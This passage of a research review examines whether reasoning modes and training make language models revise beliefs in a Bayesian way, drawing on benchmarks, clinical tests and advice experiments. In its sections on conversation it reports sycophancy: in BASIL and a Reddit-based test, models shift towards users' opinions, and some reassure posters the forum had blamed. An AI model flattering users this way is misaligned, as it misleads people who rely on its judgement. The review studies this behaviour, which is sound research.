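However, training did not make the models' confidence more appropriate. GPT-4o labelled expressed certainty as matching the strength of the reasoning in 66.1% of the thinking models' responses on MATH-500 and 67.9% of the other models' responses. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 40.9% and 46.7%. This label is the closest to coherent revision because it concerns how sure a model should be. But GPT-4o was given the correct answers when labelling, so it may have labelled confidence as justified partly because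 the answer was right.

The advantage of training may also shrink in larger models. At 2 billion parameters, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL was 18.3 points more accurate on MathVista than its non-thinking counterpart, but at 32 billion it was only 1.7 points more accurate. None of these benchmarks introduces new evidence during a question, so they test whether a model corrects its own work, not whether it revises its beliefs by the right amount when given a new fact.

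### More reasoning in the same model

Some developers let users set a reasoning model's effort level, which changes how much it reasons without changing the model itself. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compares GPT-5 at minimal and high effort on four diagnosis tasks, with 200 cases each and five repetitions. Two tasks use real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in children, use probability models built by an expert.

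The researchers tested whether a model's decision about a patient contains information that its stated probability leaves out. Let *p* be the stated probability, *A* the decision (diagnose, rule out or defer) and *θ* the patient's true condition. The first measure is the conditional mutual information I(*A*;*θ*|*p*), which is zero if the decision adds no information about *θ* beyond *p*. The second is how much the error in predicting *θ* falls when the prediction uses both *p* and *A* instead of *p* alone. Lower is better on both measures, and brackets show 95% intervals.

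| Task | Information left out, minimal effort | Information left out, high effort | Fall in error, minimal effort | Fall in error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.145 (0.112 to 0.179) | 0.075 (0.042 to 0.109) | 18.4% (1.0 to 31.7) | 9.9% (2.9 to 17.8) |
| Crying | 0.223 (0.187 to 0.259) | 0.190 (0.139 to 0.241) | 6.3% (−0.4 to 11.4) | 6.9% (2.2 to 10.7) |
| Fever | 0.145 (0.113 to 0.177) | 0.094 (0.056 to 0.132) | −0.1% (−0.2 to 0.1) | 1.9% (0.3 to 3.3) |
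| Diabetes | 0.019 (0.013 to 0.026) | 0.046 (0.018 to 0.074) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.0) | 0.9% (−0.3 to 1.9) |

High effort looks better than minimal effort on the first measure in three of the four tasks and worse on diabetes. Only the heart disease intervals are separate on that measure, and the gap between them is small. The two measures disagree on fever, where mutual information is lower at high effort but the fall in error is larger, with intervals that don't overlap. Averaged over the tasks, the fall in error was 6.2% at minimal effort (−1.2 to 13.5) and 4.9% at high effort (1.3 to 8.5). The overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but a large benefit across tasks should have been easier to see.

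These figures measure whether a model's actions match its statements, so they are less direct evidence about revision than another check in the study. The researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition, the probability given each possible value of some further fact about the patient, and the probability of each value. The weighted average of the conditional probabilities should equal the first probability, just as 0.632 and 0.097 averaged to 0.30 for the throat patient. The models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model fitted to the true probabilities. No model was consistently best, so GPT-5 at high effort was not reliably more coherent than GPT-5 at minimal effort.

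This is less surprising if the benefit of reasoning comes from specific calculations. A diagnosis prompt that gives no likelihoods leaves the model less to calculate than ProteinWorld did, so extra tokens may help little.

### Training on correct updates

A developer can also train a model to update well without teaching it to write out intermediate steps. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a game in which the model recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, then learns which one the user wanted. The user has one of 624 possible sets of preferences, which the model is not shown. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights.

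A program can play this game using exact Bayesian inference. It starts with every set of preferences equally likely, applies Bayes' rule to each choice the user makes, and picks the correct flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing gets 33%. Llama 3 70B, the best language model not trained on the game, reached 58% after five rounds, and several small ones hardly learned. Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor extending the game to 30 rounds meaningfully improved the results.

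Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on ten conversations for each simulated user. In one version of the training data, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after one round → five rounds | No extra training | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
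|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

The program's wrong guesses made better training data than the correct answers. This is probably because the correct choice in round one depends on preferences nobody could know yet, so it is largely noise to a model trained on it, while the program's guess always follows from the evidence seen so far.

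The assistant in these conversations just names a flight, without any reasoning text. Yet after training only on flights, Gemma improved from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on shopping for real products. Like choosing flights, those tasks involve inferring what someone wants from earlier choices, so the gains don't show that the model would interpret a medical test better.

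The gain was also less clear with real people. Untrained models did well with them from the start, probably because most people prefer cheap flights, but unlike the trained models, they didn't improve as they saw more choices.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models learned to update. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability each trained model gave to the tokens "1", "2" and "3". The Gemma model trained on Bayesian guesses matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one trained on true choices matched it 69% of the time.

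The Bayesian-trained model's mistakes were also more reasonable. When its answer differed from the program's, it assigned an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to the last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Its uncertainty also tracked the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.30. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly affect either model, as Bayes' rule requires.

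Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to estimate each model's beliefs about the user's preferences. After the last round, the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs were closer to the program's (a KL divergence of 0.35) than those of the model trained on true choices (0.45). Copying the Bayesian-trained model's beliefs into the other model raised its agreement with the program, but not to the Bayesian-trained model's level. The model trained on true choices therefore seems to have had worse beliefs and to have used them less. The evidence that it used them less is incomplete, though, because conversations with better estimated beliefs were not significantly more likely to have better choice probabilities.

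In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained for a different kind of coherence, which involves no new evidence. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its previous answers visible. Its probabilities may vary from one answer to the next but shouldn't shift in a predictable direction, a requirement called the martingale property. Llama-3.1-8B's average probabilities did shift over about the first five answers, then stabilized.

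To remove this drift, Kim and colleagues trained the model to make its early predictions match its later ones. If $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the model's average prediction for the answer *k* steps ahead, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{k_1<k_2}\left[H\left(\hat p^{(k_2)},\hat p^{(k_1)}\right)\right]$$

where *H* is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. The later prediction serves as a fixed target, so only the earlier one moves.

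The training greatly reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Llama's accuracy stayed about the same as when it was asked once, provided the prompt included a few of the model's ordinary answers. On CommonsenseQA, it was 77% with five such answers and 78% when asked once. Calibration error on that test, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.107 to 0.067 with five answers in the prompt but rose to 0.114 with one. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, had earlier found that self-training on automatically generated texts gradually made the beliefs of T5, an older language model, more coherent.

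A model whose probabilities never changed would fully meet Kim and colleagues' training goal. Their method may therefore teach a model not to be swayed by its own answers, which is the fault He and colleagues describe, but it can't teach the model how much to change its probabilities when a test comes back positive. The main experiments used single-letter answers, so nobody knows whether the training would reduce entrenchment in long written reasoning.

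### The missing comparison

Bayesian teaching raises a problem for every experiment that switches thinking on and off. A model trained to think has learned to write at length before it answers, and it may have had much less training in answering directly. Its score with thinking off may therefore be lower than the same network could achieve if a developer had trained it to answer directly.

Suppose a model gives the throat patient a probability of 0.63 with thinking on and 0.45 with it off. If a copy trained to answer directly would give 0.58, reasoning accounts for only 5 of the 18 percentage points of difference, and the other 13 come from the model's lack of training in direct answers. Gemma 2 9B's rise from 37% to 76% in the flight game shows how much direct answers can improve.

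Training on reasoning might make immediate answers worse, although the evidence is indirect. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to find a path through a branching graph. The training examples showed only the successful path and gave no reason for choosing one branch over another. As training went on, the models became very confident at the first branch, whether or not they chose correctly. Their chance of succeeding on a single attempt rose, but their chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts eventually fell. This didn't happen when the examples ran backwards from the target, which removed the choice between branches.

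If larger thinking models are similarly overconfident at the start, switching off their reasoning would leave them no chance to correct a hasty first choice. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost solutions by forcing more variety in the opening words, so the training seems to have suppressed alternatives without erasing them. But they didn't compare models with thinking on and off, and the graph models had only about half a billion and one billion parameters.

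Switching off a model's reasoning mode probably doesn't explain the whole benefit of reasoning in Filbry and colleagues' games, because two of their five models have no such mode and also drifted far from the oracle. Those two models had no special training in updating either, so their results don't establish how well a model with such training could do when answering directly.

Resolving this doubt would require training two copies of one base model on the same updating problems, with the same correct posteriors as targets. One copy would learn to state the posterior immediately and the other to reason first. Each would then answer new problems in the way it had learned. Varying the limit on the second copy's reasoning length would separate the effect of extra tokens from the effect of training. The two OLMo-3 versions come closest to this design because they share a base model, but they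 learned from different examples, and Nyandwi and colleagues tested them on mathematics and academic questions. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help models that already reason in words.

ProteinWorld would suit such an experiment because its problems can be made larger. If direct answers matched step-by-step answers with four proteins and one reading but did worse with eight proteins and six readings, that would support the view that reasoning helps by giving the model more room to calculate. If they matched at every size, most of the gap that Filbry and colleagues found would have come from lack of practice.

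## Whether the gains extend to evidence without stated probabilities

The clearest gains from reasoning came where the prompt stated every probability or rule, as in ProteinWorld and the conversations of Sadhu and colleagues. A doctor who learns that a feverish patient has just come back from the tropics is given neither. Before applying Bayes' rule, she has to judge how much more common such a trip is among people with malaria than among other feverish patients. If the true ratio is 3 and a model takes it to be 20, step-by-step arithmetic won't correct the mistake. Reasoning could still help the model recall relevant facts, which is a different benefit from room to calculate. In 20 Questions, reasoning made models more consistent with likelihoods that nobody had stated, though only for familiar animals and yes-or-no questions.

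### Checking a model against its own likelihoods

Imran and colleagues built the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) to compare a model's updates with its own likelihoods. They obtain the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior in separate runs of the same model. Because the list of possible answers may be endless, they compare two answers at a time, $c_1$ and $c_2$, given evidence $x$:

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\ln\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\ln\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

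For a coherent model, the expected and observed changes in log odds are equal. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after the words "My favourite author is", a model gives Jane Austen a probability of 0.010 and William Shakespeare 0.020, so the odds on Austen are 0.5. The researchers then measure the probability of a sentence about liking social observers when it follows each author's name. If it is 0.0006 after Austen and 0.0002 after Shakespeare, seeing the sentence first should triple the odds on Austen to 1.5. But when the sentence comes before "My favourite author is", the model gives Austen 0.012 and Shakespeare 0.016, so the odds are 0.75, which is only 1.5 times the original. The expected change in log odds is therefore ln 3, or 1.10, and the observed change is ln 1.5, or 0.41.

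The BCC is the correlation between expected and observed changes over thousands of such comparisons. GPT-4o wrote the material for ten topics, each with at least five possible answers, twenty pieces of evidence and three conversational openings. The listed scores range from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and larger models generally scored higher. The models updated in the direction their own likelihoods implied in 64% to 76% of comparisons.

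A model can have a high BCC and still make large errors, because correlation ignores scale. A model that always moved 37% of the required distance, as in the Austen example, would score a perfect 1. The slope of the fitted line shows this error, though it may understate how well the models judge evidence. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lowest where the evidence sentence was least probable as a piece of text, so some of the shortfall may come from unusual wording.

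Since these pretrained models wrote no reasoning, the study is no test of whether reasoning helps.

### Updates that weaken over a long game

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used the BCC to track models' beliefs during games with hidden information. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played three games: a repeated game against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a three-player form of poker with twenty cards, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word. The researchers trained probes to read each model's belief about the hidden fact from its activations, and asked the model directly.

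They computed the BCC's expected update from a likelihood model of the game instead of the language model's own likelihoods, and left the rest of the measure unchanged. If one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and another plays it 40% of the time, seeing A should double the odds on the first type. The odds should double whether A appears in round 2 or round 12, because the opponent's strategy never changes.

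The updates were fairly coherent at first but became less so. The BCC of the internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated game, and by turn 3 of poker and The Chameleon. For Llama in the repeated game, the slope began near 1 and dropped, so the model reacted less and less to each new move.

Part of the decline in the repeated game could be a limit of measurement. After ten rounds against the opponent in the example, a perfect Bayesian would typically give the right type odds of about 28 to 1. Doubling those odds raises the probability only from 0.966 to 0.982, which a probe or a rounded answer can easily miss. But by turn 3 of a poker hand with twenty possible cards, a player is nowhere near certain, so this can't be the whole explanation.

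The models also had trouble combining inferences. With the larger models, probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when that meant matching past moves to one of two stated strategies. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had separate strategies for "blue" and "red" rounds. Written reasoning should make it easier to combine intermediate results, and Sobotka and colleagues mention chain of thought as a possible remedy. But they measured these internal beliefs at the end of the prompt, so the drop in accuracy occurred before the models had written any reasoning.

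### How far a new finding should shift a diagnosis

Medical schools have long tested this kind of judgement with the script concordance test. A question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis, adds one new finding and asks how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. *The script concordance test* (Custers, 2018) describes a scale from −2 (the finding almost rules the diagnosis out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (the diagnosis is now almost certain). A panel of experts answers the same question, and a candidate earns credit according to how many of them chose the same option, so there is no single correct answer. If six of ten experts choose +1 and three choose 0, an answer of +1 earns full marks and an answer of 0 might earn half.

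McCoy and colleagues turned 750 such questions, from ten medical datasets, into a benchmark for language models, which they published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. The comparison group comprised 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives scores for five of the ten models:

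| Model | Trained to reason at length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Yes | 52.1% |

The reasoning-trained models matched or beat students on several examinations but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, tested four models and found that GPT-4o scored about five points higher than o1-preview, although o1-preview usually scores higher on medical benchmarks.

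The table can't show what reasoning did, because no model was tested both with and without it. PcMED Project suggests that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible under uncertainty. That might be true of o1-preview, but it doesn't fit well with o3's first place.

Reasoning-trained models chose the extremes too often. They also seldom chose 0, according to a passage from the published study quoted in Hippo Education's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*. In Bayesian terms, they treated findings with a likelihood ratio near 1 as if they were informative. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) states that some recent improvements to reasoning made the overconfidence worse.

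The scale may produce some of this overconfidence. Its midpoint describes the change in probability, while its ends describe the final probability. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a diagnosis from 0.60 to 0.94, close to "almost certain", but raises a rare diagnosis only from 0.01 to 0.09. A model that treats +2 as "strong evidence" will give the same answer in both cases and lose marks in the second, even if it has estimated the finding's strength correctly. Custers also discusses the worry that candidates can inflate their scores by choosing options strategically. If experts rarely pick the ends of the scale, a model can gain marks simply by avoiding them.

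Models without written reasoning also give extreme answers. In the triage task in Samanta and colleagues' BayesBench, patients reported symptoms turn by turn, and some exaggerated or played them down. Models classified each case as emergency, urgent, observation or routine. Larger models were better at recognising how a patient communicates, but models still tended to move urgent and observation cases towards emergency or routine. So reasoning training isn't necessarily the cause of the extreme answers on the script concordance test.

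Newer models do better overall on clinical cases. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports scores from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4 on a measure that covers the successive stages of a case. The models were good at naming the diagnosis once the data were complete but weak at the start, when they had little information. The measure scores the answer at each stage, not the size of the change between stages, so the higher scores aren't evidence that newer models revise their beliefs better.

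### Revising a risk estimate in intensive care

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, separated the effect of new evidence from the effect of the model's earlier opinion. Using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator, they asked models at several points in each stay to estimate the patient's risk of needing one within 24 hours. Most of the detailed results come from Qwen3-8B.

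First they kept the model's earlier assessment fixed and altered the patient's breathing measurements:

| Altered measurements | Subtle change | Moderate change | Strong change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse: average shift in stated risk | +16.4 points | +30.9 points | +45.2 points |
| Better: average shift in stated risk | −11.7 points | −18.7 points | −25.6 points |

This model shifted its estimate in the right direction in 87% to nearly 100% of cases, and stronger evidence almost always produced a larger shift. Neutral information didn't move the estimate at all, and repeated information moved it by 0.7 points on average.

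The model's risk estimates moved more after bad news than after good news. A low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, so Zeng and Zhang divided each shift by the room available in that direction. After this adjustment, the imbalance reversed slightly for subtle changes but remained for moderate and strong ones.

Bayes' rule doesn't predict equal shifts on this adjusted measure either. Starting from 0.30, evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 raises the estimate to 0.63, which is 47% of the way to 1, while evidence that divides the odds by 4 lowers it to 0.10, which is 68% of the way to 0. At low risk, a Bayesian should therefore appear to react more to good news. The model instead reacted more to bad news, and when the evidence was strong, this difference was largest in the patients it had rated least at risk. However, the "matched" changes may not have been equally strong evidence.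 For example, a steep fall in a patient's oxygen level may be more informative to a doctor than an equally steep rise.

Zeng and Zhang then kept the evidence fixed and changed the earlier risk estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 points. They treat this as a sign of undue influence, but the right shift depends on what the earlier estimate represents. If it summarised independent information, a shift of 26 points would be far too small. For example, with current evidence that has a likelihood ratio of 4, a prior of 10% should rise to 31% and a prior of 90% to 97%, a difference of 66 points. The new estimate should not shift at all if the earlier one added nothing to the current record.

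The effect on accuracy is better evidence that the influence of the previous judgement was harmful. Across 4,580 assessments, showing Qwen3-8B its own previous judgement increased its error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%. Average error also rose in the seven other models, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters, though in some it rose by less than a point. Prompts that told the model to consider the evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on its earlier estimate, did not make its updates reliable.

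Qwen3-8B assessed these patients poorly even without the earlier assessment, with a Brier score of 0.281, which is worse than always answering 50%. Its earlier assessments were therefore mostly noise, and a model with more medical knowledge might benefit from being shown its own. Revision was poor in these experiments, but they varied the evidence, the history and the instructions, so they don't show whether reasoning would improve it.

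### Looking for evidence that could refute a guess

In the studies described so far, the researchers chose the evidence. A person investigating a question also chooses what to look for, and may look only where their theory is likely to succeed. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this, and did compare the same models with thinking switched on and off.

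The researchers adapted an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three numbers of its own, learns whether they obey the rule, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. A test is compatible if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess and incompatible if they don't. They divide the number of incompatible tests by the number of compatible ones and treat a low ratio as confirmation bias. They ran 80 games per model, then a second task, the Blicket test, in which the model places objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on.

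| Task and model | Solved, thinking off | Solved, thinking on | Ratio, thinking off | Ratio, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rules, Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Number rules, Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Number rules, Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Blicket test, Qwen3-8B | 11% | 32% | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Blicket test, Qwen3-14B | 25% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Blicket test, Qwen3-32B | 64% | 57% | 1.00 | 0.54 |

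Thinking raised success in five of the six comparisons, while the share of tests that contradicted the model's guess fell in five of the six. The introduction to *Failing to Falsify* links longer reasoning to lower confirmation bias. These comparisons don't support that link, and according to the paper's results section, reduced bias doesn't explain the gains from thinking.

However, the falling ratio is weak evidence that thinking made the models more biased. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models wrote about eight tokens per turn, too few to check whether a triple fitted their guess, so some of their incompatible tests may have been mistakes. With thinking on, they wrote more than a thousand tokens per turn and could build a triple that fitted.

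A compatible test can also refute a guess. For example, the opening triple −9, 55, −71 satisfies four possible rules: all the numbers are odd, the middle one is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of 3. Suppose the model guesses "all odd" and tests 7, 3, 1. This test fits the guess and splits the four rules in half, because it obeys the first and last and breaks the other two. If the four rules were equally likely, no yes-or-no test could do better. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection and answer that their hidden rules are generally broad, which makes incompatible tests more useful.

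The timing of the successes shows more clearly whether the models revised their guesses. GPT-4o, which had no thinking mode, found the rule in 11% of games after an average of zero turns. Its opening guess was therefore already right in every game it won, and it never moved from a wrong rule to the right one in 45 rounds of feedback. Qwen3-32B with thinking on solved 41% of its games after an average of nearly eleven turns, so many of its correct answers must have replaced wrong ones. The game tests only part of what a doctor does, because a "no" to a triple that fits the guess disproves the guess outright, and the model never has to decide how much weight to give doubtful evidence.

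The effect of advice also depended on whether thinking was on. One prompt told the model to pick a property of its last triple and test the opposite, and another told it to track both the hidden rule and its complement. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but those averages match the results for only the six models with thinking on. Across the five without it, success rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt and fell to 13% with the second. Telling a model which test to run next may work better than the general critical-thinking prompt of He and colleagues because it changes the evidence the model receives.

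Jhaveri and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on its own reasoning and tests from games played with the "opposites" prompt. On problems from the 2025 AIME, they told the model when its answer was wrong and let it retry up to five times. The original model eventually solved 33% of the problems and the retrained one 60%. The 32-billion-parameter version improved only from 73% to 80%, which could be chance.

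## Whether holding firm in conversation is good revision

Often the only new information in a conversation is that someone disagrees, and the model's earlier answer is still in its context. If the model repeats that answer, it may be right to do so or it may be ignoring a good objection, and the reply can read the same in both cases.

Whether a model should hold firm against an objection depends on how much more likely the objection is if the model's claim is false than if it is true. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, to a patient's infection being bacterial, and the doctor disagrees. If she challenges every answer, right or wrong, her objection is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the model should stay at 0.80. But if she objects to 60% of wrong answers and only 20% of right ones, her objection is three times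 as likely if the claim is false. The odds should then fall to 4 to 3, and the probability to about 0.57.

Even at 0.57, the model should still answer "bacterial", so counting changed answers can't distinguish a model that moved to 0.57 from one that ignored the doctor.

A repeated objection should also change the probability less than a new, independent one. If two more doctors with the same record object independently, the probability should fall to 0.13. But it should stay near 0.57 if the first doctor repeats her objection twice, because someone who has objected once will probably do so again whether or not she is right.

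### When the model can see its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, varied the advice a model received and whether it could see its own first answer. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Then they gave it advice supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, and asked for a final answer. The researchers made up this advice, so they could have the adviser agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left Gemma's first answer in the chat or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

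The adviser's stated accuracy determines the likelihood ratio. With two options, disagreement from an adviser who is right half the time should not change the model's confidence. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, disagreement is like the doctor's objection, with a ratio of 3. If Gemma starts at 0.80 and the adviser is 70% accurate, disagreement should lower its confidence to 0.63 and agreement should raise it to 0.90.

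Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after disagreement. A third of the cases involved disagreement, so Gemma changed its answer in about 39% of those.

That figure alone doesn't show stubbornness. A Bayesian switches only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. A model that was 75% confident in every answer should switch for half the advisers, those with accuracies of 80%, 90% and 100%. Gemma's confidence varied from question to question, so the right switching rate could be higher or lower.

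The difference between showing the model its first answer and hiding it is better evidence of a fault, because that answer gives the model little information that it couldn't work out again from the question. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. A little extra firmness may be reasonable. Gemma sometimes changed its answer without any advice when the first was hidden, so its answers are noisy, and seeing the first gives it a second sample of the same knowledge. But showing the first answer eliminated those changes, which seems like more weight than one noisy sample deserves.

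Kumaran and colleagues report that models also made the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to disagreement compared with agreement. Some asymmetry is correct, since in the example above confidence should fall by 17 points after disagreement but rise by only 10 after agreement. To allow for this, the researchers divided each observed change by the change that Bayes' rule predicts.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the model was told that the adviser had trained on exactly the same dataset, and two such models may share mistakes. Agreement would then be weaker evidence than the stated accuracy implies, so a model could reasonably discount it. Shared mistakes would also make disagreement weaker evidence when the adviser's accuracy is below the model's own confidence, so they can't justify overreacting to it.

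A model can therefore be too slow to revise an answer visible in its context and too quick to change it when someone objects. Making the model more resistant to changing its answers would reduce the second fault but worsen the first.

Training a model to reason evidently doesn't remove the attachment, because OpenAI's o1-preview had the choice-supportive bias too. However, the researchers gave it only 150 questions per combination and had no version of it that answered without reasoning. (Their list of models also includes "DeepSeek R1", but the identifier beside it belongs to an ordinary chat model with 7 billion parameters.)

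### Separating evidence from pressure

A user's message can contain evidence, such as a new symptom, and it can also pressure the model by showing which answer the user wants. Atwell and colleagues separated these in BASIL by presenting the same evidence in three ways. In one example, Anna skips a friend's wedding because it is too far away, and the evidence is that she supports three children and can't take more days off work. The first wording is neutral. It gives the evidence and asks how likely it is that her action was moral. The second says that a named person believes it was moral because of that evidence, and the third says "I believe" instead.

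The named person is a control. An opinion can be evidence, so a model may reasonably move when it hears one. But nothing in the prompt suggests that the user knows more than the named person, so any further movement for the user is probably sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues measure it in log odds:

$$\text{user effect}=\ln\frac{P_{\text{user}}}{1-P_{\text{user}}}-\ln\frac{P_{\text{named person}}}{1-P_{\text{named person}}}$$

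The last column below converts the average user effect into its effect on a belief of 0.80.

| Model | Shift from neutral wording to a named person's opinion | Further shift for the user's opinion | A belief of 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 0.85 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 0.83 |
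| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 0.81 |

For GPT-4o-mini, a named person's opinion had about four times the additional effect of attributing the same opinion to the user. A test without the named-person control would have counted both effects as sycophancy.

The first column of shifts is less reliable than the second. The neutral prompt tells the model to suppose "we know" that the evidence is true, while the other two mention it only as somebody's reason for an opinion. The evidence may therefore have seemed less certain in those prompts, which could explain the small negative shifts of the two Llama models. The comparison between the named person and the user avoids this problem because those two prompts have matching wording.

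Most of the departure from Bayes' rule was there before the user gave an opinion. Averaged over the six models, the typical gap between a model's stated posterior and the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods was about 0.30 with the neutral wording and 0.31 with the user's opinion. This average hides some accidental corrections like those described earlier. When GPT-4o-mini's neutral answer was too low, the user's opinion reduced its error by 0.104, and when the answer was too high, the opinion increased the error by 0.097.

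Atwell and colleagues also tried to correct the fault through training. They picked 600 of Llama 3.2 1B's most coherent posteriors and trained the model to give them under all three wordings. The user effect fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the shift for a named person's opinion rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The trained model favoured the user less mainly because it now deferred to other people too. Its total shift from the neutral wording fell from 1.161 to 0.776, but rose from 0.505 to 0.774 when the researchers averaged five sampled answers instead.

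BASIL doesn't compare reasoning with immediate answers, since its prompts asked for a number and forbade any explanation. It also doesn't test whether a model holds firm when a user disagrees, because the user never contradicts the model. The user's opinion favours the outcome in question, as the evidence usually does, so the study measures whether the model moves too far towards that opinion. Its three wordings would still suit a test of thinking mode. If thinking improves revision, it should reduce the effect of the user's opinion without reducing the response to the evidence.

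### Evidence that arrives turn by turn

A conversation also spreads evidence over many messages. This shouldn't matter to a Bayesian, because the same hundred coin flips support the same estimate whether they arrive together or one at a time. Samanta and colleagues compared the two in BayesBench and found that the format changed the estimates of smaller models most. For Qwen 2.5 3B, they also varied how many flips each message contained:

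| Flips per message | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Bayesian estimate, in percentage points | 26.4 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 18.2 |

Forgetting the early flips can't explain the result, since each request for a prediction also included the total number of heads and tails. Ten messages of ten flips produced better estimates than one message of a hundred, so a conversation isn't always worse. Samanta and colleagues attribute the problem to splitting very short items across turns.

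A second experiment tested whether talking to a user changes how a model weighs the user's story. It used 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether the poster was at fault. In the passive version, the model received the story in pieces with neutral acknowledgements between them. In the active version, another model played the poster and told the same story in its own words, while the tested model replied as an adviser.

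In the active version, models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault. This bias was greatest early on, when the story was mostly background, and larger models reduced it as more damaging facts arrived. By the end, active conversation increased error when the forum had blamed the poster and reduced it when the forum hadn't. These effects largely cancelled out for most models, which became more lenient without becoming much worse, on average, at matching the forum's verdicts. The net increase in error was clearest in Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B.

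The simulated poster's manner (neutral, apologetic or defensive) made no significant difference to the error in the final verdict, but it did affect the advice. When posters apologised, models argued against a justified admission of fault in 6% to 20% of turns, compared with at most 5% when posters were neutral or defensive. In one case where the forum blamed the poster, Llama 3B told the poster they had done nothing wrong.

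In the active version, unlike the passive one, the model talks with a user and sees its own earlier advice. The leniency could come from siding with the user or from staying consistent with sympathetic replies it had already written. Hiding those replies, as Kumaran and colleagues hid first answers, would help separate these two explanations.

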